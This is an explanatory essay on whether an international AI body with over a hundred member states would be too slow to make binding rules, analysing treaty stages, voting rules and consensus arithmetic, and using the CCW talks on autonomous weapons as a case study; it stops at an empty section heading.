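# Would an AI body with over a hundred member states be too slow to make binding rules, and what could be built instead?

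## What does it take for an international body to make a binding rule?

Governments make rules for one another mainly by treaty, and a treaty often creates an international body to oversee it or write further rules under it. A binding rule is one that a state must follow under international law. Soft law, which includes declarations, principles, voluntary codes and most technical standards, carries political weight but no legal obligation. No worldwide body has yet made a binding rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In August 2025 the United Nations, which has 193 member states, set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), but neither can make binding rules. Some governments want more, including Türkiye, whose president,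 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, urged the General Assembly in September 2026 to move faster toward a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

The usual objection to a body of this size is that it would be too slow. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry (2024) argued that the G7 countries, working in small, like-minded groups, had moved faster and got more concrete results than 193 members with very different interests could. Kerry added that AI is not ready for centralised governance because it evolves rapidly and only a small group of experts holds most of the data about it. Earlier that year, in *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) described the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for an AI regulator, as the work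 of decades. This is only partly right, because the agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, though its power to inspect all of a country's nuclear material rests mostly on agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970.

People in the UN system concede much of this. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a Geneva audience in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). At the same summit, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Unlike the difficulty Baerbock described, this one doesn't depend on the number of states, because a dispute between Washington and Beijing is just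 as much of an obstacle when only two countries are negotiating.

Kerry's evidence also has a gap, since only one of the examples cited, a Council of Europe treaty, is a binding agreement between states. The G7 code of conduct is voluntary, the AI safety institutes are national bodies, and the EU's AI law applies within the EU. Very large bodies can produce soft law too, as UNESCO did when its entire membership adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. A fair test has to compare soft law and treaties separately.

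The objection contains three separate claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- A large membership slows decisions. To test this, one would compare bodies of different sizes doing the same kind of work.
- AI moves faster than the resulting pace. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has come close to saying so, warning in July 2026 that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*.
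- Other structures do better. Speed alone would not establish this, because a quick rule that leaves out the states where companies train frontier models achieves little.

### From mandate to enforcement

Suppose a group of states wants to require every company that trains a frontier model to let outside inspectors test it before release. They first need a mandate, the written instruction that sets what a negotiation may discuss, for how long and to what end. In most large bodies, the plenary, the meeting of all members, grants it. States that dislike the idea have good reason to fight hard at this stage, because a mandate to "explore options" can delay treaty negotiations for years. If they accept a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, they concede from the start that there should be one.

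Drafting comes next. A plenary is too big to write a text, so it usually hands the work to a smaller working group, which studies the question or prepares a draft and then reports back to the plenary for a decision. The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, prepares papers and organises the meetings. Diplomats seldom have the authority to settle contested wording themselves. They send it back to their capitals, where ministries of trade, defence and technology may each want changes, and the next session may be months away.

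Negotiators settle a treaty's final text when they adopt it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the default rules, a conference can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another method. Adoption does not bind any state, and signature usually does not either. A government that signs shows that it intends to join and must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty.

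A state accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent. Most treaties set no deadline for ratification, and an election can replace the government that signed with one that has no interest in the treaty.

A treaty usually enters into force, and so starts to bind, once a set number of states have ratified it. Setting a low number brings the date forward but may leave important states outside. Requiring ratification by particular named states gives each of them a veto. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications and entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the inspection rule could enter into force with dozens of members without applying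 to any frontier developer.

The last two stages are national legislation and enforcement. Companies are not parties to treaties, so each member has to write the duty into national law and give somebody the power to enter a laboratory. For enforcement, members report on what they have done, the secretariat or an inspectorate checks this, and the members decide what to do about a breach. They have no police force, so they usually rely on publicity, the loss of some benefit of membership, and sanctions by other states. Each of these can stall if the accused member has allies in the body.

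Membership size affects some of these stages more than others. All members take part together in the mandate, drafting and adoption stages, so an extra hundred delegations could plausibly slow those down. Countries ratify the treaty and pass national legislation separately and in parallel. The United States Senate must approve a treaty whether it has five parties or 193, and the larger treaty need not wait for its slowest member if it can enter into force after a small number of ratifications.

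### New treaties and rules under old ones

A body that a treaty has already empowered can make binding rules much faster than states can bring a new treaty into force, because its members consented in advance to certain decisions. UN members, for instance, agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. States did not have to sign or ratify the order, although each still had to change its own law.

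The saving comes only after governments have negotiated the founding treaty, which has to go through every stage itself. Governments that are giving up a future veto also tend to define the new body's powers narrowly. The first binding rule on AI could therefore take much longer than the fiftieth. Changing an ordinary treaty is slow too, because an amendment usually needs its own round of ratifications, and under the Vienna Convention a party that does not accept the amendment stays bound by the old version.

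Soft law appears sooner largely because it doesn't require signature, ratification or entry into force. Stokel-Walker reported that Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU argued at the Geneva summit that technical standards, a form of soft law, were the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI. A standard can become binding later if national legislators write it into law, but until then a state may ignore it.

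### Who decides, and by what majority

How many members must agree depends on the decision rule. Under consensus a proposal passes if no member formally objects. That is a little weaker than unanimity, since a reluctant state can stay silent without voting in favour, but each member can still block. A simple majority needs more than half of the votes. A qualified majority needs some larger share, often two thirds. If all 193 UN members took part and nobody abstained, the numbers would look like this:

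| Decision rule | Votes needed to pass | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | 97 |
| Two-thirds majority | 129 | 65 |
| Consensus | No formal vote | 1 |

The membership is the same in every row, but the number of states needed to block a decision ranges from nearly a hundred to one. Weighted voting changes that number again by giving some members more votes, based on population, money or some other stake. At the International Monetary Fund, which has about 190 members, votes largely follow financial contributions. The United States holds roughly 16 per cent of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent.

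A body can also give some decisions to a council, a smaller organ that the members elect or appoint to act for all of them. The Security Council, for example, has fifteen members. An organisation's size is therefore a poor guide to how many states must agree to a decision, and Kerry's version of the objection applies most directly to a plenary that works by consensus. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) gives the more general version, that inclusivity makes a universal process legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

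### How fast AI is moving

The simplest standard for judging whether a rule-making body is too slow is the interval between AI model releases. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 models from ten Chinese developers shortens the interval to a little over six days. Models also go out of use quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 14 October. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported a six-week half-life for models in use, based on figures from the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel's customers are largely software developers, who probably switch sooner than most users.

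Release counts exaggerate the pace, because companies decide what to call a flagship and some new models are mainly cheaper versions of old ones. It is better to measure what the models can do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the past year to have brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before October 2025.

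The doubling is a central guess with wide margins. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Progress on messier work may also be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a separate analysis of public data, also points to a speed-up, with strong evidence in three of four measures. It found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

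As a rough guide, a detailed description of frontier AI stays accurate for about six months to a year. That period could shrink, since METR attributed most of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI's help with the research and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it.

### Why thresholds age faster than duties

Whether a delay makes a rule useless depends partly on what the rule contains. Suppose negotiators in March 2026 had made inspection compulsory for any model scoring above 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test released that month. The best model then scored 0.37 per cent, against 100 per cent for people, so the threshold would have seemed far off. By 3 September, 新智元 reported, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in the standard test and 99.9 per cent when run with a particular software framework. The treaty's threshold would have been out of date in about six months,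 less time than most working groups take to hold two meetings.

Thresholds in computing power wear out in a less visible way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's overall capability, or "effective compute", as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

The multipliers are the gains from better algorithms and architectures. A treaty can cap or count training compute, but the multipliers keep growing. If, for example, they tripled every year, a model trained just under the treaty's threshold four years after the drafters chose it would have 81 times the effective compute of one trained just under it on the day they chose it. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that these gains now account for a large part of AI progress.

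A duty such as "Test each model for its ability to help build weapons, and do not release it unless you can control the risk" contains no such number, so it makes as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. But applying it takes judgement, and somebody with enough access to exercise that judgement. Anthropic's safety policy shows the difficulty. It contains a trigger for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, a ratio that should not go out of date. In early November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this trigger, while Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, read METR's findings to mean that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company conceded that it had met the trigger, based on the progress it expected. If a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about a sentence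 the company wrote, governments would disagree about a treaty duty too, and some of the arguments they avoided when drafting it would return when it had to be enforced.

Drafters often compromise by putting the duty in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that members can change more easily. Some annexes use tacit acceptance, under which a change binds everyone on a set date unless enough members object. This keeps a rule up to date but doesn't shorten the wait for the first version. A well-worded duty that took five years to enter into force would still make sense, but at the 2026 rate Anthropic and OpenAI would have released nearly a hundred flagship models before it applied.

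## Why does each added member slow a decision?

Each country that joins a negotiation brings one more speech, one more counterpart for every existing member and, under consensus, one more possible objection. These costs grow at very different rates:

| Members | Pairs of members | One five-minute statement each | Chance of consensus if each member accepts with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
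| 10 | 45 | 50 minutes | 90 per cent |
| 100 | 4,950 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 37 per cent |
| 193 | 18,528 | 16 hours 5 minutes | 14 per cent |

Speaking time grows in proportion to membership, but it contributes least to delay. The UN usually holds two three-hour meetings a day, so one round of statements from 193 members takes almost three working days. Even ten rounds would take less than six weeks, so speaking time can't explain why a treaty takes years.

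The number of pairs grows much faster. Each of n members can pair up with n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of pairs of members, and a body of 193 states has 18,528 pairs. Most pairs have nothing particular to settle, though a universal body would never finish if each had to strike its own bargain. A chair can instead consult each delegation in turn, which takes 193 conversations. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, expect states to centralise more of a body's work as numbers rise, partly for this reason. They also assume, but did not measure, that more participants make negotiations "slower and more cumbersome".

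The serious problem is that any member can block a consensus. If each of n members accepts a text with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is pⁿ. Even if each of 193 governments were 99 per cent likely to accept, they would fail to reach consensus about six times in seven. For an even chance of consensus, each would need to be 99.6 per cent likely to accept.

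The decision rule can matter far more than the number of members. Suppose that 100 members each independently accept a text with probability 0.9. If consensus requires all of them to accept, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Cutting the membership to ten would raise the chance to 35 per cent. Keeping all 100 members but switching to a two-thirds vote would reduce failures to less than one in a billion.

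However, voting helps only a text that already has enough support. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a text, it wins a two-thirds vote about 38 per cent of the time with 10 members, 9 per cent with 100 and 3 per cent with 193. The chance falls because the share who accept tends to be closer to 60 per cent in a larger group. If each member's chance of accepting were well above two-thirds, adding members would make the text more likely to pass.

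### The price of agreement and the price of being outvoted

Governments know roughly how this arithmetic works, and many still insist on consensus. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), offered an explanation. They divided the expected cost of acting as a group into two parts. Decision-making costs are the time and effort a member spends on reaching agreement. External costs are those that other people's actions impose on a member, including decisions the group takes against that member's wishes. If k members out of n must agree, then:

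total cost(k) = external costs(k) + decision-making costs(k)

External costs fall as more members must agree to a decision, and they reach zero under unanimity, because no member will consent to its own harm. Decision-making costs rise as more members must agree. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the model, defines the best rule as the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs. If decision-making costs were zero, a rational member would always choose unanimity.

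The difficulty of reaching a decision rises most steeply near unanimity, because members become impossible to replace. Under majority rule, a member that demands too much for its vote may lose out to one that asks for less. Under unanimity, everyone else needs its consent, so it can gain by holding out. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, gives the example of towns where any 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80 per cent to agree is much easier than getting all of them to agree, since an owner who holds out for a large payment may find too few allies to block the exception and end up with nothing.

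A consensus among 97 states and a simple majority of 193 both need 97 governments to agree. On Buchanan and Tullock's account, the larger body should find those votes more easily, because it can turn to 96 others if a member asks too much. But they also thought that size makes agreement harder when the rule stays the same, because assembling 501 votes out of 1,000 takes more work than assembling 51 out of 100.

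The model may also help explain why AI is a hard case. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand near-unanimity wherever a decision could severely harm them, as when a government redefines property rights. A state with a frontier AI company, or one that fears permanent dependence on another state's, could easily see an AI treaty that way. They considered divided communities the worst placed, because near-unanimity takes more bargaining than such communities can manage and their members fear one another too much to accept anything less. The UN's membership is about as divided as a community can be. Buchanan and Tullock advised such groups to decide fewer things together, which would favour a narrow treaty on a few dangers over a comprehensive one.

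But Buchanan and Tullock were writing about citizens, who can't easily leave. A state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to ratify it. Voting is therefore less risky for states, but also less useful, because the treaty may not bind the states that opposed it. In 1982 the UN's conference on the law of the sea adopted its convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and has never joined.

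Laboratory experiments support parts of the theory. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had 17 groups of five people choose their own voting rule before each of nine rounds, then pick a point on a grid. Each player lost more money the farther the point was from a personal target, and the group paid a fee for every vote it collected. Players wanted rules that required more votes when a bad outcome cost more and votes cost less, as the model predicts. No group chose unanimity, and earnings fell as the required number of votes rose. However, the experimenters built the rising cost of votes into the game, so the experiment tests how people choose rules given that cost but doesn't measure how much harder agreement becomes as more votes are required.

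A better test of size comes from Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. They asked 101 people, mostly Oxford students working in groups of three or seven, to divide a sum of money. One player's proposal came to a vote, and if it failed, the sum shrank by half and the group tried again. First proposals passed at these rates:

| Rule | Three players | Seven players |
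|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Unanimity | 74 per cent | 67 per cent |

Larger groups failed more often under both majority rule and unanimity, and groups of both sizes failed more often under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock had also expected size to do more harm under stricter rules, but the experiment produced no evidence of this. If anything, the success rate fell more with size under majority rule, although the difference between the two drops was not statistically reliable. Part of the effect of size came from greedier proposals. Under majority rule, proposers kept an average of 1.21 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.75 times in groups of seven.

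A result from seven students may not hold for 193 governments. Delay also hurt every player because the pot shrank, whereas a state that wants no rule on AI gains from delay.

### When an extra veto makes no difference

The figure of 14 per cent for 193 members assumes that governments decide independently, but real voters don't. In Miller and Vanberg's seven-player groups under unanimity, players accepted proposals 91 per cent of the time. If the six players responding to each proposal had decided independently, all six would have accepted about 57 per cent of the time. In fact 67 per cent of proposals passed, probably because a fair offer tends to please everybody.

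Correlation of this kind can make consensus much more likely. If 193 governments each accept with probability 0.99 but always vote the same way, consensus succeeds 99 per cent of the time. But if two rivals each distrust whatever the other likes, a change that wins over one can lose the other's vote, making consensus less likely than the formula implies.

The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players explains which extra members matter. A veto player is any person or group whose agreement is needed for a change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) showed that adding veto players can shrink the set of changes they all prefer to the status quo, but that some additions have no effect.

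Suppose states are negotiating how strictly to inspect AI laboratories, on a scale from 0 (no rule, as at present) to 10. Each state has an ideal level and prefers levels closer to it. A state whose ideal is 3 would accept anything up to 6, since 6 is no further from 3 than 0 is. If three states have ideals of 3, 6 and 9, they can all accept any rule up to 6. Adding a hundred states with ideals between 3 and 9 doesn't change that limit, and Tsebelis would say that the original members "absorb" them. Adding one state with an ideal of 1 cuts the limit to 2, and adding one with an ideal of 0 makes agreement on any rule impossible.

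Real negotiations cover several questions at once, so a new member with moderate views on inspection may be an outlier on cost or access to technology. New members are therefore absorbed less often than this example implies. Still, the example shows why the number of members is a poor guide to how difficult a negotiation will be.

Suppose 13 states have serious doubts about a text and each accepts it with probability 0.9, while each of the other 180 accepts it with probability 0.9999. The 13 alone would reach consensus 25.4 per cent of the time. Adding the other 180 lowers that to 25.0 per cent. If the doubters are the states with the most powerful AI companies and their closest rivals, a small club of those states would find it almost as hard to reach consensus as the UN would.

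Most small states probably do resemble the 180 on most questions. A small government that blocks alone uses up goodwill it needs elsewhere, and many delegations have too few people to follow every line of a technical text. Chairs can also sometimes override a lone objector. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the chair declared decisions adopted over Bolivia's explicit objection, reasoning that consensus does not give one country a veto. Few chairs would try this with China or the United States, so states with the same formal power to block differ in practical power. Koremenos and colleagues similarly observe that on some issues only a few of the many states involved "really drive the issue".

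Changing the decision rule removes individual vetoes. Tsebelis cites the European Union, where the Single European Act of 1987 replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting on many matters. Governments that had each held a veto became, in the theory's terms, a single collective player. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years, although membership had just grown from ten to twelve. The voting rule was not the only cause, since the governments had already agreed on the goal of a single market and set a deadline of 1992.

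### How large bodies cope with their numbers

States usually negotiate in blocs. The EU's 27 members often speak through a single representative, and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members. If all 193 UN members spoke through ten blocs, they would form 45 pairs of blocs, and a round of five-minute statements would take 50 minutes.

Whether blocs make blocking less likely depends on how each bloc settles its position. If every member can veto its bloc's position, and every bloc can veto the final text, the text still needs 193 acceptances and the chance of consensus is still 14 per cent. Blocs help when their members already agree or settle their differences without a veto. But they can make bargaining more rigid, because a coalition that has spent weeks agreeing on a position will be reluctant to reopen it.

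Kahler (1992) argued in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* that having many members is a manageable obstacle. After 1945, a few powerful countries did much of the hard bargaining inside institutions that were open to many. In trade talks, for example, the main exporter and the main importer of a product could negotiate a tariff, and the other members then received the same terms. When more countries demanded a real part in negotiations, they formed coalitions and delegated work to smaller groups. The Cairns Group, an alliance of agricultural exporters that included Australia, Argentina and Thailand, bargained jointly in the trade round that began in 1986. Some scholars whom Kahler cites credit the group with real influence as a go-between, while others think the great powers still dominated.

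Kahler's cases give good reason to doubt that a hundred members make agreement impossible. They are weaker evidence about AI, because in trade and fishing most governments wanted some agreement and argued about its terms. Coalitions and committees can organise governments around a common interest only if one already exists.

Countries can also trade across issues. If one government cares most about inspections and another about access to computing power, each can give way on the issue it cares less about. Koremenos and colleagues expect states with very different interests to widen an agenda for this reason. A larger membership can even help, because a country that does badly in its dealings with one partner may make up for it with another. The calculations above use fixed probabilities, so they leave out cases where a government would reject a single rule but accept it as part of a package.

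The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, illustrates this. Only fourteen developing countries had joined by 1989, according to a history that Kahler cites. The following year its members agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries replace the banned chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. But packages also have drawbacks. They give negotiators more to argue about, let a country hold up the whole deal to gain something on one part of it, and may collapse if one part fails.

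A large membership can also leave no government willing to do the work of building an agreement. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to neglect interests their members share, because each member receives only a small part of the benefit and hopes that others will pay. Suppose that preparing a treaty and winning support for it costs one government $50 million and produces $1 billion in benefits, divided equally among the members. With ten members, each receives $100 million, so any of them would gain by doing the whole job alone. With 193, each receives about $5 million, so any government that did the job alone would lose money.

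Benefits are rarely equal, though. A state that receives a fifth of a $1 billion benefit gains $200 million, however many small countries share the rest. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) applied this part of Olson's argument to states, noting that those large relative to the group have more reason to provide shared benefits and to organise others to do so. A body that adds small members can therefore still have leadership if at least one large member wants an agreement.

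None of this identifies a single best size, and Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to depend on the problem states are trying to solve. They expect restricted membership where governments have strong incentives to cheat, because enforcement becomes harder as numbers grow. They also expect it where governments are unsure of one another's intentions, because demanding entry conditions keep out those that don't mean to comply. They expect wider membership where the main dispute is over who gains.

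Frontier AI has all of these problems. A country might hide a training run, rivals doubt one another's motives, and states without AI companies want a share of the benefits. For such mixed cases, Koremenos and colleagues suggest limiting membership to deal with cheating and widening the agenda to address how gains are divided. They present these ideas as conjectures that they don't formally derive, and other features of an issue could easily outweigh them.

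Another of their conjectures may matter more for AI. They expect large bodies to build less flexibility into their agreements, because every renegotiation involves more parties. Commodity agreements with around forty members, for example, are renegotiated much less often than monetary arrangements among the G7. A rule whose numerical thresholds go out of date within months would then be very hard to keep current. As a remedy, they mention giving a central organ the power to adjust the terms.

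### Weak texts instead of late ones

The formula pⁿ assumes a fixed text that each member either accepts or doesn't. Negotiators instead keep softening a text until the last objector accepts it. A large body working by consensus may therefore finish on time with a rule that does very little.

The inspection scale makes this effect easy to calculate. Under consensus, the strictest possible rule is twice the ideal of the least willing member. Suppose that members' ideals fall at random, and evenly, between 0 and 10. The least willing of n members then has an average ideal of 10/(n + 1), which gets closer to zero with every country that joins. Under a two-thirds vote, the least willing third can be outvoted, so the limit depends on a member about a third of the way up the scale. On average, the strictest rule that could pass would be:

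| Members | Under consensus | Under a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 193 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

Expanding the body from 10 members to 193 reduces the rule's strictness by more than 90 per cent under consensus, but by less than 10 per cent under a two-thirds vote. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation treats preferences as random draws, which real ones aren't, and leaves out trades across issues. But as long as new members vary in their views, a larger body is more likely to include a member that wants almost no rule.

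A treaty is usually weak because it contains exemptions, long transition periods and phrases such as "where appropriate", which let each government decide what it has promised. Something similar happened in Miller and Vanberg's experiment, where virtually every proposal under unanimity gave something to all the players, while many proposals under majority rule left some of them out. Giving everyone a share is an attractive way to divide money, but in a safety rule it can mean giving every reluctant government the exception it wants.

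How much this matters depends on which member is least willing. If that member is home to a leading AI company, a weak text may be the best one available, since a stronger text would not bind that company at all. If it has no advanced AI industry, weakening the rule to win its support loses much more than it gains. Negotiators could instead offer it an opt-out or let it join later. Waiting for everyone to agree also has an advantage, because governments are probably more likely to carry out a rule they accepted than one passed over their objections.

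Any comparison of large and small bodies therefore has to look at what they agreed as well as how long they took.

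## How do working groups delay decisions, and why are they used?

A large plenary leaves the drafting to a working group partly because going through a text with every delegation would take too long. If 128 delegations each wanted two changes to a draft, and each change took ten minutes to explain and settle, one pass would take about 43 hours, or seven days of UN meetings. Many of the changes would also reopen passages that delegates had already agreed. The ambassadors who attend a plenary cover many subjects at once and largely read out prepared statements, which makes it hard to find wording that everyone can accept.

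A working group is often no smaller than the plenary. Many UN working groups are "open-ended", which means that any member may attend, and they usually decide by consensus, so any state that could block a decision in the plenary can also block it in the group. But the lawyers and technical specialists whom governments send can talk informally and try out wording without committing anyone.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how this affects a timetable. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon, each in a separate protocol. The parties began informal discussions in 2014 and have met in an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts since 2017.

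### Where the time goes

Under consensus, members often agree on a mandate only by leaving the main question open. In 2023, CCW members gave the expert group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the wording. The group then spent three years on what the document should contain, without the authority to decide whether it would be legally binding. In early 2026, according to a UN transcript, its chair told delegates that he would keep strictly to the mandate and did not plan to include recommendations in the report.

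A working group also needs a chair, and UN bodies usually share such posts among regional groups. In September 2025, three of the CCW's groups reported that they had no candidate to chair that year's annual meeting, which was two months away. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, found one in October, on the understanding that members would cut the meeting from three days to one. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament newsletter. The Eastern European group also gave up its turn to nominate a president for the 2026 Review Conference, a larger meeting that CCW members hold every five years. The turn passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, but the president who served, Julien Thöni, came from Switzerland, which belongs to neither group.

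Meetings also need rooms, interpreters and money. Organisers cancelled the expert group's first session, planned for August 2017, because members had not paid their contributions, so the group met for only five days that year, in November. In 2025 members still made the next year's meetings conditional on available resources and reminded one another to pay.

Even a funded group has little time to meet. Under its 2023 mandate, the CCW group met for ten days a year, about 4 per cent of working days. In 2026 it met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, so a delegate who needed new instructions on the last day of the first session had to wait almost six months to use them in a formal meeting. More frequent sessions would shorten these gaps, but only up to a point, because ministries need time to study a text and small governments send the same few diplomats to many bodies.

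At the end, the group adopts its report by consensus, so any state can insist on removing a passage. The CCW group still agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Some of the agreed wording only postponed an argument. An earlier draft counted technological components as part of an autonomous weapon system only if they were "functionally integrated". The final text refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same thing and avoided terms they might understand differently. Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), arguing that it could cover a much looser network, including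 equipment that is not a weapon, and that the question will probably return in later negotiations.

The report then goes to the plenary, where the same states can reopen it. A government that did not object to a passage in the group, perhaps because the group could not bind it, can still object in the plenary. If the plenary wants more work, it has to agree on a new mandate, and the cycle begins again. CCW members gave the expert group eight mandates between December 2016 and November 2026.

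### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members first took up the subject in 2013, when, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes, they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. The dates of the sessions since then add up to 111 working days:

| Year | Session days | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 | First informal meeting |
| 2015–2017 | 5 each year | Two more informal meetings, then the expert group's first session |
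| 2018 | 10 | Ten possible guiding principles |
| 2019 | 7 | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020 | 5 | Discussion only, with one session lost to the pandemic |
| 2021 | 20 | No agreed recommendations |
| 2022–2026 | 10 each year | Elements of an instrument, in September 2026 |

Held back to back, these sessions would fill 22 working weeks. The group was short of time, but meeting for more days didn't reliably lead to more agreement. It finished the guiding principles, which affirm that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, in a year when it met for seven days, but it could not agree on recommendations in its busiest year, when it met for twenty.

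By autumn 2026 most governments wanted to move on to negotiations. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 members sit, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to do so. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

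The vote came from a parallel track that supporters of new rules had opened in 2023. That track had already produced a report by the Secretary-General and two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly decides by majority vote and could open treaty negotiations itself, but its members have so far used it to put pressure on the CCW, probably because they want the main military powers to stay in the talks. The 163 votes overstate support for a binding rule, since the resolution refers to "an instrument", the same ambiguous word as in the 2023 mandate. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count from the following month by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, puts support at 98 states. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that this count includes states that are merely open to negotiating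 a binding instrument.

A dispute over who could speak disrupted the opening day of the Review Conference on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute had also disrupted two other CCW meetings, which ended the week before without adopting their agendas. Løvold explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and wanted any member to be able to stop them. Its main target was the European Union, which had often used its time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine. Many international bodies would have settled this by majority vote, but CCW practice requires consensus even on procedure.

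Once members got to the substance, they bargained over what the expert group should do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the proposal:

| Time | The expert group's proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
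| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" in any form, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing it. Løvold's newsletter is published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but JURIST described the same outcome. The working group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The group must again work by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it at every later step.

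Supporters had reasons to defend the compromise. Thöni called it a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, and negotiators told reporters for NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still function. It also replaced a mandate to consider elements of an instrument with one to produce the instrument itself. But thirteen years after the talks began, members have not agreed to negotiate a binding rule, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol on any weapon since 2003.

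### Slow work and deliberate delay

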